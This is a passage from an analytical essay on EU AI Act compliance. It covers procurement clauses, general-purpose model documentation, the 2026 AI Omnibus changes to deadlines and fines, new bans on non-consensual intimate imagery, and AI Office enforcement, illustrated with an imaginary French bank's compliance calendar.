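The clauses are an annex to a contract and cannot replace it. Van Eecke and Gallego Capdevila write that the clauses omit intellectual property, acceptance, payment, delivery deadlines, applicable law and liability, among other things. But their post later lists "costs and liabilities" among the subjects the clauses cover. Wall's article suggests an explanation: the clauses include indemnities, under which one side covers certain losses of the other, but not a complete set of liability rules. A buyer should assume that the main contract still has to deal with liability.

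Van Eecke and Gallego Capdevila suggest that private companies adapt the clauses one by one and attach them to new or existing contracts. Suppliers could offer a tailored version to win customers' trust, and buyers would get a "baseline level of protection". They expect this to shorten negotiations and reduce disputes but give no examples of companies that have tried it.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a specialist in public procurement law, was much less impressed by the update. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he called it "really minor" and mostly a matter of cross-references to the final Act. His main example was Article 8 of the clauses, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which leaves all the substance to two annexes, one blank and the other nearly so. He also found the commentary unhelpful on how to fit the clauses into a complete contract. He thinks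 buyers need a library of developed options for each annex.

He was writing about public buyers, but the objection applies at least as much to private ones. If the imaginary French bank buying a tool to rank CVs attaches the full version of the clauses and leaves the annexes as they are, it has a clause on accuracy but no agreed level of accuracy. The bank and its supplier still have to decide how to measure errors, which groups of applicants to test the tool on, and what happens if it fails. "Baseline level of protection" therefore overstates what the clauses provide, and they work better as a checklist of what to negotiate.

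Wall is more positive than Sanchez-Graells and treats the clauses as a library to pick from. But he thinks even the light version may be too much for many purchases. If a marketing department buys a text generator that uses no personal data, the supplier's standard terms probably cover most of what matters. A demand-forecasting system may need more, even if it is not high-risk, because bad forecasts could hurt the business. Wall would consider borrowing the full version's pre-delivery assessment for such a system. A company should weigh its commercial risk as well as the Act's risk class when it chooses clauses.

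### What the supplier of a general-purpose model provides

Companies that build products on somebody else's general-purpose model have a legal claim to some information. Under Article 53, the model's provider has to prepare different documents for different readers:

| Document | Who can expect it |
| --- | --- |
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office and national authorities |
| Information for building the model into a system (Annex XII) | Companies that do so |
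| Summary of the training content | The public |

The list in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII* includes the model's intended tasks, the types of system a company can build it into, the acceptable use policy, the release date, and how the model works with other software and hardware. A company needs this information to decide, for example, whether the supplier permits its planned use.

A company that only uses a finished product does not get the Annex XII information. Cooley's summary of the April webinar is unclear on this point because it says that system providers must tell users about the AI's "capabilities and limitations". The general legal duty to do so applies only to high-risk systems, as in the speakers' own decision tree.

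The Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds detail to these duties. It was still a draft when Van Eecke and Regenhardt presented it in April 2025. Their slides describe a standard documentation form, which the provider would update as needed and keep old versions of for ten years. The provider would also publish contact details so that companies building on the model could request information. Open-source models without systemic risk were exempt from these transparency measures, so a company that chose an exempt model could end up with less documentation.

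The AI Office published the final Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all providers of general-purpose models, as Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and the third is for those whose models have systemic risk.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Van Eecke and Regenhardt said that following it could help a provider demonstrate compliance, and that the AI Office could take this into account when setting a fine. They added that the Code gave no presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards will give that presumption once they exist. A provider that does not sign has to show compliance in another way, such as a gap analysis, and may face closer scrutiny, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*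 (2025).

A supplier's signature of the Code is a good sign for a customer but does not replace a contract, because the supplier makes its commitments to the regulator and the customer may not be able to enforce them. Customers also had reason to negotiate because models released before August 2025 had two extra years to comply. A company building on one of these models could be left waiting for documents it needed immediately, unless its contract required the supplier to provide them sooner.

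## July 2025 to December 2026: planning while the deadlines moved

Van Eecke and Regenhardt (2025) had pointed out in *Understanding the EU AI Act* that the Act's duties start before its fines, so a company should plan for the date a duty starts. The threat of lawsuits in the meantime was narrower than it may have sounded. The Commission's statement that injured people could already go to court covered only prohibited practices, whereas Cooley's summary of the webinar mentions injunctions without limiting them to those practices.

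### His criticism of the Act

In July 2025, the chief executives of 44 companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the Act for two years. Van Eecke said in the Financial Times that the Act ignored "the most important thing for industry, which is certainty", according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025). His criticism was reasonable, because companies were still waiting for standards and guidelines, but a pause also creates uncertainty, at least until it becomes law.

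He made a broader criticism in the same newspaper in November. Cooley's notice, *How the EU Botched Its Attempt to Regulate AI*, quotes him as saying that the Commission's "fundamental error" was to treat AI as a product when it is a constantly evolving process, but gives no more detail of his argument. The high-risk rules do borrow heavily from product safety law, under which a manufacturer tests and documents a product before selling it. But they also impose duties that continue after the sale, such as monitoring and incident reporting, so the Act doesn't treat AI entirely as a fixed product.

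By August 2026 he was calling the Act "a messy piece of legislation", in an interview for Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

### The November 2025 proposal

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Harmonised standards for high-risk systems were late, and many countries were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise those systems. The Commission therefore wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other compliance tools. Once it decided that these were adequate, companies would have six months to comply for Annex III uses and twelve months for Annex I products. If no decision came, the rules would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

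Van Eecke and Eastwood pointed out that the proposal had no clear test for "adequate". Citing an internal document, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties* that EU governments had the same complaint. Some also asked what would happen if the amendments did not pass before August 2026.

Van Eecke and Eastwood ended their December article with seven pieces of advice:

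1. Plan for the later high-risk dates, but also model an early start.
2. Track the standards, because their availability might be the real trigger.
3. Prepare for a gap if the proposal is late, including lawsuits and uneven enforcement between countries.
4. Review the GDPR basis for training models and using sensitive data, and assess bias checks on a model separately from those on the system.
5. Expect trouble with labelling, because developers' tools may not keep pace with disclosure duties, and document reasonable efforts.
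6. Keep the evidence for self-assessments, even if registration is abolished.
7. Watch for changes in how companies prove compliance and which authority they deal with.

The first is the most useful. For example, if the Commission had declared the tools adequate on 1 October 2026, the Annex III rules would have started on 1 April 2027, eight months before the final date. A company that needed nine months to prepare would have had to start before the decision. Any decision before 2 June 2027 would have brought forward the start date for Annex III systems.

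The third item was also sensible. The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original high-risk rules would have applied. The risk that it would come too late was real in December, though probably small by July, since the negotiators had reached a compromise in May. The last item gives a company very little to do.

### What became law

The final law differs from the proposal in several ways that matter to a company:

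| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Six months after a Commission decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | Twelve months after a decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex III systems exempted under Article 6(3) | No registration | Registration, with less information |
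| Machine-readable marks, for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias | Wider permission, with safeguards | Wider permission, but only where strictly necessary |
| AI literacy | A task for the Commission and member states | Still a duty for companies, but weaker |
| AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

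*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had requested the fixed dates. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, had wanted to keep the link to standards. The high-risk rules will now start on the fixed dates even if the standards are late again, so SMEunited's concern remains.

Data protection authorities, consumer groups and doctors had opposed the proposal to end registration, and they largely won. A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt must still enter it in the EU database. Anyone who stopped their registration preparations in December because of the proposal had to start again.

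The permission to use sensitive data now covers deployers and systems that are not high-risk. For example, a company that wants to check whether its recruitment tool disadvantages an ethnic group may process data on ethnicity only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it after correcting the bias, and record why the data was needed.

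For most breaches, the maximum fine for small mid-caps (companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized) is now the lower of the two figures. A mid-cap with €100 million in turnover would face a maximum of €3 million for breaching the transparency duties, down from €15 million. The change does not cover prohibited practices, for which that company's maximum is still €35 million.

### The new Article 4 and two problems in Cooley's summary

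Under the new Article 4, companies still have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, which requires a company to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result.

In their July 2026 post for Cooley, Van Eecke and Regenhardt describe the change less accurately. They write that the duty shifts from companies to the Commission and member states, which will "support and facilitate" companies' efforts. That is roughly what was proposed. They add that the substance of the obligation remains, but a hurried reader could conclude that training had become optional.

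The Commission had estimated that its proposals would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, with just over half coming from ending companies' literacy duty. Companies still have that duty, so the real saving is probably smaller.

The post's advice to suppliers of high-risk systems for public authorities is riskier, because it says they have until 2 August 2030 without limiting this to systems already on the market. A supplier that launches a new recruitment system for a ministry in 2028 should expect to comply from the first day. Van Eecke and Eastwood had correctly described the 2030 date in December as a deadline for "legacy systems".

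### Systems already on the market

The AI Omnibus clarifies that the exemption for older high-risk systems belongs to the type and model, and not just to the individual units sold before the deadline. It works like this:

1. A provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, for example in November 2027 for an Annex III use.
2. It may go on selling identical units in 2028 and later, with no additional duties or certification.
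3. If it significantly changes the design after the deadline, the changed system has to meet all the high-risk requirements.

The new dates also extend an exemption to every Annex III system launched between August 2026 and December 2027.

Van Eecke and Eastwood noted that this differs from the rules for physical products such as electronics, and they expected most businesses to speed up launches to beat the deadline. Launching before the deadline could be very valuable for a device with fixed software.

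The exemption is much less useful for software that changes every few weeks. In its explanation of the rule, the European Union first says that the design must remain "unchanged", then that a "significant change" ends the exemption. Van Eecke and Regenhardt wrote "materially unchanged", which seems a fair reading, but a developer cannot tell from any of these phrases which updates would end the exemption.

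Recital 177 of the original Act helps a little by treating a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". That is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. But an exempt system has probably never had a conformity assessment, so there may be no list of planned changes to compare an update with.

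For a tool that ranks job applicants, my best ordering of typical updates, from safest to riskiest, would be:

- A security patch or a new button should be safe.
- Retraining the same model on recent applications is uncertain, because it could change who gets an interview.
- Replacing the ranking model with a large language model would probably end the exemption.
- Adding an assessment of video interviews almost certainly would.

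A provider could keep the exemption by leaving the product unchanged, but few software companies can do that for long while competitors improve theirs. Customers may also insist on a compliant product. The exemption probably delays compliance for most software providers by some months or a couple of years. A provider that wants to use it should keep proof of the first sale, a copy of that version and a log of every later change.

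Van Eecke's complaint about products and processes is strongest here. A rule about "units" of a "type and model" makes sense for a scanner, but a cloud service has no obvious units, and its design may change continually.

### The French bank's calendar

Suppose the imaginary French bank started using its CV-screening tool in 2025 and launched its customer chatbot in spring 2026. It is also thinking of replacing the CV tool with one that first goes on sale in early 2027.

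| Item | Original calendar | After the AI Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current CV tool | High-risk rules only after a significant design change from 2 August 2026 | The same, from 2 December 2027 |
| Replacement CV tool | High-risk rules from the first day | High-risk rules only after a significant design change from 2 December 2027 |
| Chatbot: telling customers that it is AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
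| Chatbot: machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Price forecast | None | None |

The bank gains the most time on the replacement tool. It gains only four months on the chatbot, and perhaps none, because the grace period covers systems "placed on the market" but, unlike the rule for older high-risk systems, doesn't mention those "put into service". A bank that built a chatbot for its own website might count only as having put it into service, so it would have been safer to add the marks by August.

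The bank also depends on its model supplier for those marks. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would add a watermark to their text that readers couldn't see, and that it planned a tool to detect it, Axios reported. Van Eecke and Eastwood's warning about labelling was useful here, because a customer using an older model would have needed to ask its supplier what it offered.

### Whether to wait or prepare

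Van Eecke's public advice on timing seems to have changed twice. In early 2025, he and Gallego Capdevila told businesses that "now is the time" to align with the Act. In December 2025, while companies were freezing their compliance work, Van Eecke cautioned in Politico that any work done then could be wasted if the rules changed. In July 2026, he and Regenhardt wrote, "Do not stand down on compliance planning."

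The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Cooley's notice paraphrases the Politico comment, so his exact words may have been more limited. The law was also still unsettled in December, whereas in July it was settled. In the same month as the Politico article, he and Eastwood were telling companies to revise their plans and keep records, which meant continuing to prepare.

Companies that prepared early would have wasted little work, because the AI Omnibus moved the dates but left most of the requirements for high-risk systems unchanged. For example, a provider of recruitment software that had started on risk management and documentation in December 2025 could use nearly all of that work later.

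Machinery makers had a better reason to wait. The final law moved machinery out of most of the Act's high-risk regime, and the Commission will set corresponding AI requirements under the separate Machinery Regulation. Some other manufacturers also benefited, because AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

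So the caution was right for product manufacturers but too broad for most other companies. Companies were unlikely to waste effort on the inventory, the check for prohibited practices or basic training, but they risked wasting money on expensive work that depended on unfinished standards, such as a full conformity assessment.

Others were more consistently in favour of preparing. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* that the proposed delay was slowing investment in compliance, but that experts saw advantages for companies that prepared early. In IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, the privacy lawyer Eduardo Ustaran thought a pause could help everyone but warned companies not to relax, because they would still be expected to work towards compliance. Lawyers and compliance specialists earn money from early preparation,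 so I give this advice somewhat less weight than the legal argument above.

Most small companies were not involved in this debate. In *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, the Dutch chamber of commerce (KVK) found that half of the entrepreneurs it surveyed did not know the law, 7% were well informed, and only 2–3% were actively preparing. Among businesses with ten or more employees, 44% expected the Act to affect them, compared with 22% of smaller ones.

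These figures don't mean that 97% of Dutch small businesses were breaking the law, since a bakery that uses AI to write its newsletter has very little to do. But some of these firms presumably screen applicants with AI or run a chatbot, and a company that doesn't know the law can't sensibly decide to wait. A one-page inventory would be a better start for them than modelling an early activation date.

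### What applies on 6 December 2026

Four days after the latest deadline, these parts of the Act apply:

- the eight original bans, and since 2 December the two new ones;
- the weaker AI literacy duty;
- the duties on general-purpose models, except for now those released before August 2025;
- the transparency duties, now including machine-readable marks for generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026.

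The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, shows that the extra time for older generative systems covered only the marks on AI-generated content. Chatbot notices and deepfake labels were still due in August.

One new ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Each ban has different tests for providers and deployers.

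A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for making such material. It also breaks the ban if the system can foreseeably and repeatably produce the material without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. The European Union suggests measures such as filters, refusal training and abuse detection. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material.

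A provider breaks the law if its image generator will undress a real person in a photo on request and has no effective safeguards, even if the product is sold for another purpose, such as advertising. An agency that uses the generator only for pictures of shoes does not break the law. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish images or changes to an existing intimate image that do not make it more revealing, such as a new background.

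Van Eecke and Regenhardt explain these tests correctly and warn that systems already on the market are not exempt. But their closing advice to review "nudification or synthetic intimate content tools" is too narrow. Any provider of a general image or video generator needs to check its safeguards, because a breach falls in the Act's highest tier of fines.

### Enforcement since August

The Commission's AI Office could use its enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. Axios reported that, as of 28 August, the office had not taken action against any company for misconduct but could demand information and access to models. Van Eecke told Axios that ordinary users might now start to notice the Act through labels on AI-generated material. He similarly said in the Financial Times that the Act had felt largely abstract until then, according to Cooley's *AI's ‘Cookie Banner’ Moment*.

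The AI Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role beyond models. With some exceptions, the office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in the same group, developed. This would usually include a chatbot sold by the developer of its underlying model, but not the French bank's system, because the bank uses another company's model.

The AI Office can inspect the premises of companies it supervises, make their promises binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching any applicable provision, including provisions for which Article 99 sets no fine. These appear to include the one on AI literacy, so a large AI developer that neglects staff training may risk an EU fine. For most other companies, the penalty still depends on national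 law.

The AI Office has to publish its decisions on breaches and binding promises, including the company's name and any penalty. Van Eecke's clients will then have an actual case to compare themselves with, which they lacked throughout 2025 and most of 2026.
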